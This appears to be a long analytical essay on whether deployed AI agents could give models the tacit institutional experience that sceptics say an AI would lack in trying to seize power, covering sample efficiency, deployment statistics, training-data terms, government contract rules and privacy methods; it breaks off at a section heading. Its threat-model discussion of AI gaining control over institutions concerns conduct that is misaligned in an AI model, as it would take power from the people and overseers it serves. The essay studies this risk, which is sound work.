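# Mass deployment of AI agents as a source of institutional experience for training

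## What is institutional experience, and why might its scarcity hold AI back?

Institutional experience is what people learn by acting inside an organisation and seeing what follows. It includes how procedures run in practice, which exceptions are tolerated, who decides what, and the unwritten rules. Some researchers fear that an AI system will one day try to acquire power, meaning control over resources, people or institutions that its developers and users did not intend. Some sceptics answer that the system would be bad at this because it would lack institutional experience and have no good way of getting it. One reply is that the experience will come from deploying AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by operating software, writing messages and reacting to what comes back. On this view, once agents work in millions of organisations, they will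 encounter what the sceptics say is missing every day, and their developers can train new models on it.

A hypothetical new employee joins the regional office of a transport agency after ten years in a similar job elsewhere. In her second week, she needs the agency to buy a software licence for 40,000 dollars. She can look up the amount above which the agency requires three quotes, the form to use and the list of people who must sign. She already knows from experience how to write a justification that a finance department will accept, and to check the supplier's contract for an automatic renewal clause. The rest of what she needs to know is specific to this office. The finance officer sends back any request whose budget code wasn't agreed by phone beforehand. The director has distrusted software suppliers since a project collapsed two years ago, so it's best if his deputy raises the purchase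 with him first. Requests that arrive after the middle of September wait until the new year, though no rule requires this.

She will learn these things when her first request is rejected, or when a kind colleague tells her. A language model trained on thousands of procurement manuals would do well on the documents and probably on the general skill, but it would have no information about the phone call, which decides whether the purchase goes through this month. More ambitious goals, such as moving a budget line or getting control of a department, depend on many more facts of this kind.

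Most of these facts are unwritten only because nobody bothered to write them down. The finance officer could put her rule on a sticky note. Other knowledge is harder to write down, and the usual reference for it is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if she believes a completely wrong theory of it. Textbooks list the symptoms of diseases for medical students, but Polanyi thought this knowledge useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. A teacher can help, but a pupil who learns to do this has still discovered something that the teacher was unable to tell him. The office equivalent might be the sense that a particular manager's "let me think about it" means no. From here on, "tacit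 knowledge" means knowledge that people use but have not written down, and often could not fully state, so it includes the sticky-note facts too.

The economist David Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) argues that much of the history of computerisation could have been predicted from Polanyi's observation. A programmer who writes explicit rules can automate only what somebody can spell out. Machine learning loosens that limit because a program can learn patterns that nobody has stated, provided it has examples. Polanyi's medical student similarly could learn diagnosis through practice but not from the book. Tacit knowledge is therefore much less of an obstacle to learning from practice than to learning from text.

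Friedrich Hayek, an economist writing against central planning, described a different obstacle. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory bits in the heads of separate people. Examples include knowing of a machine that stands half idle, a surplus stock that could tide a firm over an interruption in supply, or the half-empty steamers from which a shipper makes his living. The shipper could easily explain what he knows, but such knowledge is spread across many people and changes from day to day. A planning board that receives it as statistics loses the useful part, because statistics lump together items that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". He also reminded readers how much they had to learn in any occupation after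 their theoretical training, which is the newcomer's problem at the transport agency.

### How language models learn

This could be a problem for AI in particular because of how language models learn. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the correct tokens a little more probable. The model learns the contents of procurement manuals through a very large number of these adjustments.

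Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, for how well it did. Training then makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. Developers favour tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that models make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. All copies of a model share the same weights, so anything learned in training is available to every copy at once.

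A model can also learn without any change to its weights, from its context, which is the text it can read while it works: instructions, documents and the record of the job so far. If a user tells it about the finance officer's phone call, it will act on that for the rest of the session. The knowledge is lost when the session ends unless somebody stores it in a note or trains it into the weights. Context holds far more detail per token than the weights do, but it also takes far more memory. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calculates the difference for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. As it reads, the model builds up a working record of about 320 kilobytes per token of context. Pretraining leaves about 0.075 bits in the weights per token read, some 35 million times less.

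### The argument that scarce experience is a barrier

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2023) made the sceptical argument in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had treated computer chess as an early sign that machines would overtake humans in every field. Lee thinks chess misled people. Both players see the whole board and the rules are fixed and known, so better algorithms and more computing power always produce a stronger player. Running an organisation also takes knowledge, which "isn't fungible". A processor can work on any problem, but knowing French literature well doesn't help someone design a rocket.

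Lee then argues that the best AI for designing rockets will come from rocket companies or partnerships with them, because they know about rockets, and that the same will be true of chip companies and chips. He says armies and defence contractors will not share their knowledge of weapons with a rogue AI. Much economically important knowledge is in no public dataset. Lee, citing Hayek, places it in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations. He expects many AIs with different strengths, none of them able to take over.

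Lee separates a weak thesis, that AI will eventually beat people at most or all cognitive tasks, from a strong one, that a single system will master a wide range of tasks so fast that it can take over the world. He concedes that the weak thesis is entirely possible and sees no "special sauce" in humans, but he doubts that progress will be so fast or so concentrated in one system. He also expects models to get better at learning from few documents, but doubts that this would make them superhuman. A physics student who reached the frontier of her subject by reading 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she knows. Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks has to come from contact with the world, as when Edison tried 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament.

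The argument may not cover every route to power. Bostrom imagined an AI that designs tiny factories and releases weapons from them all over the globe, without needing to understand anybody's approval process. Lee answers that most of the work in an invention comes after the idea, that this work needs a lot of human help, and that people don't help unless they understand what they are doing and why. If he is right, even exotic routes depend on institutions at some point. Otherwise, an AI might be able to gain power without institutional experience, and the scarcity of that experience would not protect anyone.

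A reader asked why an AI could not persuade the people who have the knowledge to share it. Lee replied that important information is scattered across an organisation, and some of it is tacit, so an AI would not collect it much faster than a person would. Lee added that if employees start getting "weirdly specific questions from a stranger", the company will notice and tell them to stop talking. This argument is good when the AI is a stranger, but much weaker when the company itself has given the agent a mailbox and access to the shared drive, because asking specific questions is then part of the agent's job.

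The data-scarcity barrier is the claim that AI cannot become competent at gaining power in institutions because the experience it would need to learn from is too scarce. The claim combines two worries. Lee's is that AI lacks access to this experience, and no system can learn from what it never sees, however fast it learns. The other is that AI learns too slowly from what it does see. It may need thousands of examples where a person needs two, and the transport agency's director has been through only one failed software project. Patel has done the most to make this second worry vivid, although neither of his essays is about takeover.

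### How much more data do machines need than people?

Learning speed in this sense is called sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent at something. Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words between birth and adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is in the upper part of the range. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion would be a million times. He adds that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that even counting all sixteen years of childhood as preparation, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data.

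Patel answers three of the objections people have raised to such comparisons. One is that evolution did our pretraining over billions of years. He replies that the human genome is about three gigabytes, of which one or two per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to hold anything like a trained network, though it might hold good settings for learning. Even if evolution explained why pretraining takes trillions of tokens, it would not explain why an already trained model still needs so much material for each further skill, when an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors to teach it.

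The second objection is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that counting sight, sound and touch raises the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf grow up with the same general intelligence as others, which suggests that the extra tokens don't explain human intelligence. This seems right, though it leaves open how much the remaining senses supply.

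Then there is size. Larger models learn more from each token, and if one counts each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses as one weight, the brain is perhaps twenty times the size of a frontier model. Patel's answer comes out of the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model. The law gives a model's prediction error L as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is an error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. When a developer splits a fixed computing budget between N and D in the best way, the term for size equals β/α times the term for data. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term may grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the error is back where it was, and the data needed falls by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With DeepMind's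 exponents, about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that is a factor of 8.5. Patel says about ten. So an infinitely large model of the present kind would save one order of magnitude out of the four to six in question. The calculation assumes that the law holds far outside the range in which anyone has tested it, but the shortfall is so large that this hardly matters for models trained in the present way.

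A stronger objection is that the newcomer at the transport agency already has a childhood and ten years of work behind her, so her second week looks more like a trained model reading its context than like pretraining. Current models are fairly good at learning from context. A model given the documentation of an unfamiliar programming interface will often use the interface correctly after a single reading. Patel grants this. He also states the optimistic conclusion that if a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps those six months could fit into the context, and nobody would have to change the weights. An AI that could do that would deal with the barrier as any new employee does, one institution at a time, without help from mass deployment.

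He doubts that it will work so simply. The working record grows with every token, performance tends to decline when the context gets very long, and whatever the model has learnt disappears at the end unless it reaches the weights, where learning is slow again. More computing can sometimes make up for less data. EfficientZero, for example, plays dozens of simulated Atari games for every step of the real one, and probably beats a human novice at an unfamiliar game after both have had two hours of play. Nobody has a good enough simulation of a finance officer to use this method.

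The inefficiency may not matter for much office work, because developers can collect many examples of common tasks and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files so that models can learn to do it, and Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of such experts. The inefficiency is more likely to matter for the September rule at the transport agency, because perhaps a dozen people know it and no data company will ever advertise for them.

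### The reply from deployment

An agent working in that office would learn the rule, at least in its context, the first time a request sat untouched until January. The reply starts from this point. It addresses the worry about access, because the agency itself has let the agent in. It also addresses the worry about speed, because a learner that needs ten thousand bounced requests may get them if its copies work in ten thousand offices.

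Patel makes the general case, again without takeover in mind. He estimates that AI companies use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing to run models for customers, and complains that this does almost nothing to improve the models. He thinks the companies are throwing away their most valuable data, because only deployment reveals what is going on inside the organisations that use a model and what mistakes the model tends to make there. He compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies in the classroom but has never been allowed to take an internship. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work alongside someone for a week and then get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer would train what the agent had learnt that week into the base model, for instance by self-distillation, which trains a model to act without some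 information as it would have acted with it. Each user's next session would then benefit from what agents had learnt in everyone's previous sessions.

Patel also says, in some tension with the rest of the essay, that every job and company is different, and that the specifics of one deployment can't be fit into a shared training run, at least while updates to the weights need so much data. Both claims can be true if methods improve. But learning the September rule is different from learning to notice that an office has unwritten deadlines, and only the second skill applies across ten thousand offices. Like Hayek's planning board, a model that has absorbed experience from everywhere could end up with sound generalities about institutions and still need someone, or some copy of itself, on the spot.

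Silver and Sutton (2025), two well-known reinforcement learning researchers, make a broader version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predict that data from agents' own interaction with the world will eventually far exceed the human-written data on which today's systems depend. They object that language models have mostly worked in short episodes, carrying little or nothing from one to the next, and want agents to have a continuous stream of experience that may last for years. They also want rewards to come from the consequences of actions. At present, a human expert often judges an action before anyone knows how it turned out, and an agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They point out that the world provides many other signals, including costs, error rates, sales and profit. At the transport agency, the signal could be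 whether the licence was bought and how long it took.

Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by humans, generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows how far a system can go beyond human examples by learning from experience. It is weaker evidence about offices, because a proof checker, unlike the finance officer, answers quickly, can be queried without limit, and resets after each query. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this type failed to move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. In 2025 they predicted that the current generation of agents could do so.

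Deployment data are records of what AI systems did in real use, what users did next and how the work turned out. In pooled training, a developer updates one shared model on deployment data from many organisations. In local learning, what the system learns stays with one customer, in stored notes, retrieved documents or a privately tuned model. The reply needs pooled training or something equivalent. If the transport agency's agent keeps a file about the finance officer and the file never leaves the agency, that agent becomes more useful there, but no other copy learns anything from it.

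Spelled out, the reply has seven premises.

1. **Text lacks the experience.** The sceptics agree with this one. If the emails, memoirs and court records in the pretraining data already teach a model how offices really work, there was never much of a barrier.
2. **Deployed agents meet it in quantity.** An agent that drafts the justification for a purchase and never hears whether the purchase went through has met very little.
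3. **Developers may keep it and pool it.** The records belong to somebody, and a government agency may well have a contract that forbids any such use.
4. **Training can absorb it.** The outcomes are late and ambiguous, there are few of each kind, and updates to the weights are hungry for data.
5. **It carries over to institutions that the model has not yet seen.** Ten thousand sets of local facts help in the next office only if they have something in common.
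6. **It includes what acquiring power requires.** Getting a licence approved with everyone's consent is some distance from getting control that people would refuse if they understood the request.
7. **It arrives before an attempt.** An AI that tries early, while it is still clumsy, fails for the very reason the sceptics give.

A chain of premises like this is easy to overrate. Someone who gave each premise a 90 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would have to give the whole chain a 48 per cent chance. The true figure is higher because the premises are not independent: a cheap method for learning from messy outcomes would make several of them more likely together. Premises can also hold in part. Developers may pool data from consumers and small firms while banks and ministries keep theirs, which would give a model plenty of experience of small firms but less of banks and ministries.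 A sceptic who relies on scarce experience to hold AI back needs at least one premise to stay false for as long as he relies on it, and doubt about a premise does not establish that.

If the reply is sound, it removes one ground for optimism, because nobody could count on AI being naive about institutions. But it may provide another. AI systems would gain their experience over months or years of deployment, while still making beginners' mistakes, among customers and colleagues who see the rejected requests and can complain about the odd ones. Silver and Sutton expect the time that real actions take to naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself, and suggest that an agent that learns from experience could notice when its behaviour worries people and change it. They also warn that agents working on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. The public's view is also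 limited, because each customer sees only what the agent did in that customer's office, and only the developer is in a position to see what the shared model has learnt from all of them.

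## How much experience do deployed agents generate, and how much may developers train on?

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of American firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20 to 23 per cent expected to use it within six months. These figures come from the best source on the subject, the Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which is run every two weeks on a nationally representative sample. Firms' forecasts of their AI use have become fairly accurate. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes a working paper in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared such forecasts with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share of AI users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025, a little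 over 20 per cent expected to be using AI six months later, and a little over 21 per cent did.

Older figures from this survey are lower partly because the bureau used to ask a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bus company that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could correctly have answered no in October and yes in December. The rise in the figures therefore overstates the growth in AI use.

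The share of firms using AI also understates the share of workers employed at such firms, because large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on a special supplement to the same survey, puts adoption at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The share reaches 50 to 60 per cent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. But in the same paper, 57 per cent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer functions, most often in sales.

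None of these figures is a count of agents. The main recent source on agent use is *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that asked 1,719 people in May and June about AI in their organisations. Among respondents from organisations with more than a billion dollars in revenue, 40 per cent said that theirs was "scaling" agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. Of all respondents, 47 per cent said that their organisation was scaling chatbots organisation-wide, compared with about 20 per cent for agents. About one respondent in five said that cost limited their organisation's use of AI.

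McKinsey's 40 per cent is probably a high estimate, even for large companies, because the sample is far from typical and respondents judged for themselves what counted as "scaling". Nearly nine in ten work for an organisation that uses AI regularly, compared with a fifth of firms in the Census data. The shares are much lower within individual functions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade magazine's summary of the survey, gives 12 per cent scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management, 10 per cent in software engineering and 3 per cent in manufacturing. Finance, legal work and human resources, where an agent would encounter someone like the transport agency's finance officer, all fall between 3 and 10 per cent.

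Government use is harder to measure. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 AI uses in their published inventories for 2024, but an entry can be anything from a chatbot to an image classifier, and the number of entries doesn't show how many tasks the systems perform.

### From using AI to seeing what happens

Suppose the newcomer at the transport agency uses AI to help her request a software licence. If she asks a chatbot to polish the justification, the model gets only a draft. If an agent files the request in the purchasing system, the model also gets the rejection and perhaps a second attempt. The September rule becomes visible only if somebody keeps the record open until January and connects the approval with the request. The Census survey would count all three cases as AI use, but only the last contains the experience that the sceptics say is missing.

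Developers' usage data give some idea of the tasks their models handle. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition of its Economic Index that most use of its Claude models a year earlier was conversational, and that sessions now increasingly consist of long agentic tasks. Work conversations in its chat and office products most often produce documents and reports (20 per cent), then explanations (9 per cent) and email drafts (7 per cent). Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30 per cent of Claude usage but 4 per cent of US employment. Management accounts for 4 per cent of sessions but 7 per cent of employment.

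The figure for management matters most here, because managing depends largely on knowing whom to ask and what people will put up with. Managers use Claude a lot, making up 23 per cent of respondents in a survey Anthropic ran alongside the usage data, but Anthropic infers that they use it for tasks other than managing. Many respondents also named judgement and management as things AI can't do. Agents thus get most of their practice in programming, where a test passes or fails within seconds, and little in work where institutional experience matters.

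Delegation also changes what the record contains. In the June data, the median chat conversation that produced a blog post had 13 exchanges, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had a single human prompt. The 13 exchanges contain many corrections, which could show a developer what the user wanted. After a single prompt, the record may contain only the finished post. Agents see more of the computer system they work in than a chat model does, but they get less information about the user unless the user returns to report a problem.

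Even the organisations often can't see the result. Eighty per cent of the people whom Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 per cent saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit. Silver and Sutton proposed profit as one of the signals from which agents might learn, but if executives cannot trace their company's profits to its AI, an agent will have trouble tracing them to a particular email it sent.

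### What developers' terms allow

Whether a developer may train on a session depends mostly on the type of account. The table summarizes the default terms as of April 2026. API customers connect their own software to a model and pay by the token.

| Developer | Personal accounts | Business accounts | API and cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On, unless the user switches it off | Off, unless the customer opts in | Off, unless the customer opts in |
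| Anthropic | The user chooses | Off | Off |
| Google | On in the Gemini app, unless the user switches it off | Off without permission | On for the free Gemini API, off for the paid one |
| Microsoft | On in most countries, unless the user switches it off | Off | Off |
| GitHub (Copilot) | On, unless the user switches it off | Off | No separate terms |

Two of these rows reflect recent changes. Anthropic did not use ordinary consumer chats for training until August 2025, when it asked users to decide. It keeps users' data for up to five years if they agree and for about 30 days if they refuse. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, turned on training for individual Copilot users in April 2026. Both changes cover coding sessions on personal plans, so they made a good deal of agent work available for training. The business terms have hardly changed. OpenAI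 stopped training on API traffic by default in March 2023, and companies now normally require a promise that vendors won't train on their data.

More institutional experience may pass through personal accounts than the table suggests. Freelancers and owners of small firms often use them, as do employees whose employers haven't bought accounts for them. In Anthropic's June data, about 35 per cent of weekday chat and office conversations were personal, and the rest were work or coursework. Anthropic does not break this figure down by type of account, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the work was done under consumer terms.

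But the work with the most steps and the most access to company systems is moving away from products whose data developers can more easily train on. The Decoder, a news site, reports that coding made up 35 per cent of Claude use in February 2026 and was shifting from the chat product to the API, where Anthropic doesn't train by default. Some traffic never reaches the developer. For instance, Amazon doesn't pass on what customers of its Bedrock service write to the models it hosts. OpenAI normally deletes API records after 30 days, so they are gone if a customer decides a year later to allow training on them.

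The exception is material that a customer deliberately submits as feedback, which Anthropic's business terms allow the company to train on. Patel's imagined thumbs up after a week's work could in principle provide both the reward and the permission to train. Few employers seem likely to allow this, because the person clicking would be releasing a week of internal correspondence on behalf of everyone who wrote it.

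### Government data

Governments matter most for the worry about power, and US federal rules on government data are stricter than the commercial defaults. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, in April 2025. It directs agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. The bar covers both what officials put into a system and what it produces. The memorandum binds agencies, which must then bind their vendors by contract, and the wording could vary between agencies.

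The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's main civilian purchasing agency, has since written a standard contract clause. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, a revised draft in June, and the final version on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors may not use government data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly authorises it. They must also keep the data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, which let it skip formal rulemaking for now. The agency can rescind the clause or make it permanent after another round of public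 comment.

How much this keeps from developers depends on what counts as government data. The March draft defined it very broadly. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) noted that the draft covered logs, metadata, and even anonymised and synthetic data. In the final clause, GSA left metadata and logs out of the definition of "Data Outputs", according to Mondaq's legal commentary *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). For learning about institutions, this may be the most important change in the document. A log might show one purchase request arriving on 10 September and leaving on 2 October, and another arriving on 20 September and leaving on 4 January. With enough such entries, a developer could infer the September rule without reading any emails.

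GSA seems to have recognized the problem, because the final clause also defines "government usage context". According to FedScoop, the term covers information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. That is close to a legal definition of institutional experience. An essay in Lawfare, written over the summer before the phrase was defined, argued that older rules protected stored files, whereas AI use exposes the work itself, including the questions people ask and the drafts they abandon. By that reasoning, a log that reveals such work should count as protected. But it isn't obvious how the new definition fits with the exclusion of logs, and vendors and contracting officers will probably have to resolve that between themselves.

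The clause has other gaps. It applies only when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature. A contractor that uses agents in its own back office to prepare work for an agency generally falls outside it, even though the agents may handle some government data. Such a contractor could learn a lot about how the agency handles invoices. The clause also covers only federal purchases made under GSA's regulations, so a regional transport agency would normally follow state or local rules instead.

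The June draft would have given the government the rights to any improvements derived from its data. The final version, as Mondaq describes it, adds an exception for "general capability gains". This exception determines who owns an improvement, not whether a vendor may train on the data. It also excludes gains that "derive from" government data, which would clearly include gains from training a model on agency records. The vendor keeps something more like the know-how its engineers pick up while serving the agency.

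The clause also makes vendors produce good training data. When a system works in agentic steps, the vendor must give the agency access to a summary of the recorded steps and a machine-readable audit trail. Federal agencies will therefore accumulate orderly records of what agents did inside them. One sentence in each contract determines whether these records can be used for training, and an administration that wanted better models could change it.

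### Why companies hold back

A private company can agree to share its own data, but often it can't agree on behalf of everyone else whose information it holds. A law firm's files belong in large part to its clients, and a supplier's price list may be covered by a confidentiality agreement that names the people who may see it. An agent that works across a whole mailbox mixes all this together, so someone would have to separate out the company's own data before the company could lawfully share it.

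In the United States and the European Union, the law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, so a manufacturer that let a developer train a public model on its process notes might lose this protection, even if no competitor had extracted the notes.

Data protection law complicates training on information about identifiable people, such as the finance officer's insistence on a phone call or the director's distrust of software suppliers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer that runs an agent for a customer usually acts as a processor, which may use personal data only on the customer's instructions. If the developer trains its own model on the data, it is using the data for its own purpose, and it becomes responsible for that use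 and needs a legal ground for it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that a developer's "legitimate interest" can be such a ground if the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. The director might reasonably expect his staff to know about his distrust of suppliers, but he would hardly expect it to end up in the weights of a commercial model, where it would be difficult to remove.

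Developers can remove names, but this hides less than it seems to. That office has only one director, so a record that mentions his position still identifies him, and a model can't learn how to deal with him from a record that omits everything particular to him.

Companies also have reason to keep their agents' experience from competitors. A bank that has spent twenty years learning which loan applications deserve an exception does not want that experience to turn up in a rival's agents. If ten thousand companies contributed equally to a pool of training data, each would supply a ten-thousandth of it and would get almost the whole benefit even if it contributed nothing, so refusing is the sensible choice for any one company. Competition authorities may also object to pooling. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords, over its use of non-public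 data from competing landlords. An agent that negotiates for several rivals with a model trained on all their negotiations might draw similar scrutiny.

None of these obstacles is absolute. Companies already give outside auditors, consultants and cloud providers access to nearly everything, and consultants' work depends on carrying experience from one client to the next. But consultants mostly don't copy the files. The legal distinction between what a consultant knows and what a client's documents contain has worked fairly well because people forget details and can't be duplicated. It is much less clear how to apply that distinction to a model's weights.

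### Ways round the limits

The simplest remedy is to pay customers for their data, as OpenAI has done by offering free daily tokens to API customers who let it train on their traffic. This provides data from real use with clear permission, but the customers who accept are those with the least confidential data, such as hobbyists and young software companies. A bank would need a far better offer. Because the problem is collective, developers could also reserve their best price or newest model for customers who contribute data.

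A developer can instead send people to work with the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both place engineers with large customers to get agents working in their systems. When a purchase request fails, the engineers can ask the finance officer why and learn that the phone call comes first. They aren't allowed to take the records with them, but they can remember that the agent skipped an unwritten step. They can then build an artificial purchasing department that has such steps and train the model there. This produces little training material, but its quality is high because a person has already worked out what went wrong. The method works only if the engineers notice the step and can put it into words.

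Developers can record their own employees instead of customers, as GitHub has done with Microsoft staff who use Copilot. The employer owns most of the records and can check outcomes months later, such as whether a purchase went through. Employees also have privacy rights, especially in Europe, but an employer can negotiate with its staff more easily than with thousands of customers. However, all the experience comes from one company, and AI companies are not typical of institutions in general.

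Technical methods try to change what the customer has to give away. In federated learning, which Google developed for the keyboards of mobile phones, the data stay where they are. The developer sends the current model to each organisation, the organisation trains it for a while on its own records, and only the resulting change in the weights goes back. The developer then averages the changes and starts again. If organisation k has n_k records out of a total of n, and its training changed the weights by Δ_k, one round gives

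new weights = old weights + Σ (n_k / n) · Δ_k

Federated learning is awkward for frontier models because developers won't want copies of the weights, their most valuable secret, in ten thousand server rooms. Training only a small add-on is possible, but the customer still needs hardware to run the full model. A skilled attacker can also sometimes reconstruct parts of the training text from the changes it caused in the weights. And federated learning still requires permission. The GSA clause forbids using government data "to train or improve" a model, wherever the training takes place.

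Differential privacy deals with the leak. It is a mathematical guarantee that the trained model would have come out nearly the same without any one contributor's data. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one contributor, and for any set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε limits how much one contributor can shift the odds of any outcome, and δ is a tiny probability that the limit fails. With ε = 1, one contributor's presence can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. To enforce the limit, the developer calculates how each contributor's data would change the weights, scales down any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds the changes together, and adds random noise comparable to that size.

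The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as a contributor. If each message counts separately, the guarantee is weak for an office that supplied a thousand messages, because the limits multiply and a combined limit of e^1000 gives practically no protection. If the whole organisation counts as one contributor, the guarantee is what a bank's lawyers would want, but it also restricts what the model can learn about institutions. One office's influence is no larger than the noise, so knowledge unique to that office is lost, while a pattern shared by a thousand offices adds up and can be learned. The model could learn that offices have unwritten deadlines, but not the September rule. This is fairly acceptable for the reply from deployment, since local notes can hold the rest.

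Differential privacy makes models less accurate. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights released in September 2025, with differential privacy from the start, and it performed about as well as ordinary models of similar size from some five years earlier. Google protected only short stretches of text, and protecting whole organisations would have been harder. The loss of accuracy might be smaller for a model that has already learnt most things from public data and needs differential privacy only in the final stage of training. But the added noise obscures rare patterns most, and many of the important patterns in office work are rare.

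### A rough estimate

All the numbers in the following estimate are invented to show how the limits combine, and readers can replace any of them.

Suppose a developer has one million agents, each completing 10 tasks a day on 250 days a year. Together they complete 2.5 billion tasks a year. If customers' terms and the law allow training on 20 per cent of these, the developer can use 500 million. If 10 per cent of those have a recorded outcome, 50 million remain. If these are spread evenly over 10,000 types of task, the developer gets 5,000 examples of each type per year.

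The number of examples a developer may train on is proportional to the permission rate. The last column of the table shows how long a developer would need to collect ten thousand examples of each type, the number a slow learner might need.

| Share that may be used | Usable tasks with a visible outcome, per year | Examples per task type, per year | Years to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 million | 250 | 40 |
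| 5% | 12.5 million | 1,250 | 8 |
| 20% | 50 million | 5,000 | 2 |
| 50% | 125 million | 12,500 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 250 million | 25,000 | 0.4 |

These figures seem to favour the reply. Even at 1 per cent, the developer has millions of real tasks a year, and ten times as many agents would offset a tenfold cut in the share it may train on. A developer may also see far more than 10 per cent of outcomes in fields like programming. It could even collect millions of examples without customers. If 5,000 employees each gave agents 20 tasks per working day, and the developer could see the outcomes of half of them, it would collect 12.5 million examples a year, as many as in the 5 per cent row.

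The averages are misleading, though, because personal accounts and small firms permit training far more often than banks and ministries do. If 19 out of every 20 permitted tasks came from personal accounts and small firms, larger organisations would contribute only 2.5 million of the 50 million examples, or 250 per type. A developer with an overall permission rate of 20 per cent would then be in the 1 per cent row for the kind of institution that a power-seeking AI would need to understand.

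Tasks aren't spread evenly either. Anthropic reports that the ten most common ones made up 24 per cent of use on Claude's website in November 2025 and 19 per cent in February 2026. The March edition of the index, Anthropic (2026), describes this as diversification, but use by business customers of the API had become more concentrated in the earlier period. If the top ten types took 19 per cent of the 50 million examples, they would have 950,000 each on average, and the other 9,990 types would average about 4,050, with many far below that. A contested transfer of budget between two departments might come up once in ten million tasks. The million agents would then handle 250 such transfers a year, and after the cuts for permission and visible outcomes, the developer could train on five of them.

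## How can a model be trained on the work its copies have done?

Suppose the transport agency has agreed to let a developer train on its records. A supplier bills the agency 18,000 dollars for 60 ticket readers, but the warehouse counted only 50. An agent finds the order and the delivery note, asks the supplier for a credit of 3,000 dollars, and drafts an approval to pay the other 15,000 now. The finance officer changes the draft so that the agency pays nothing until the credit arrives, because this supplier stops answering emails once it has some money. Nine weeks later the supplier issues the credit. The developer wants the next version of the model to handle such disputes better.

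### From the log to a new version

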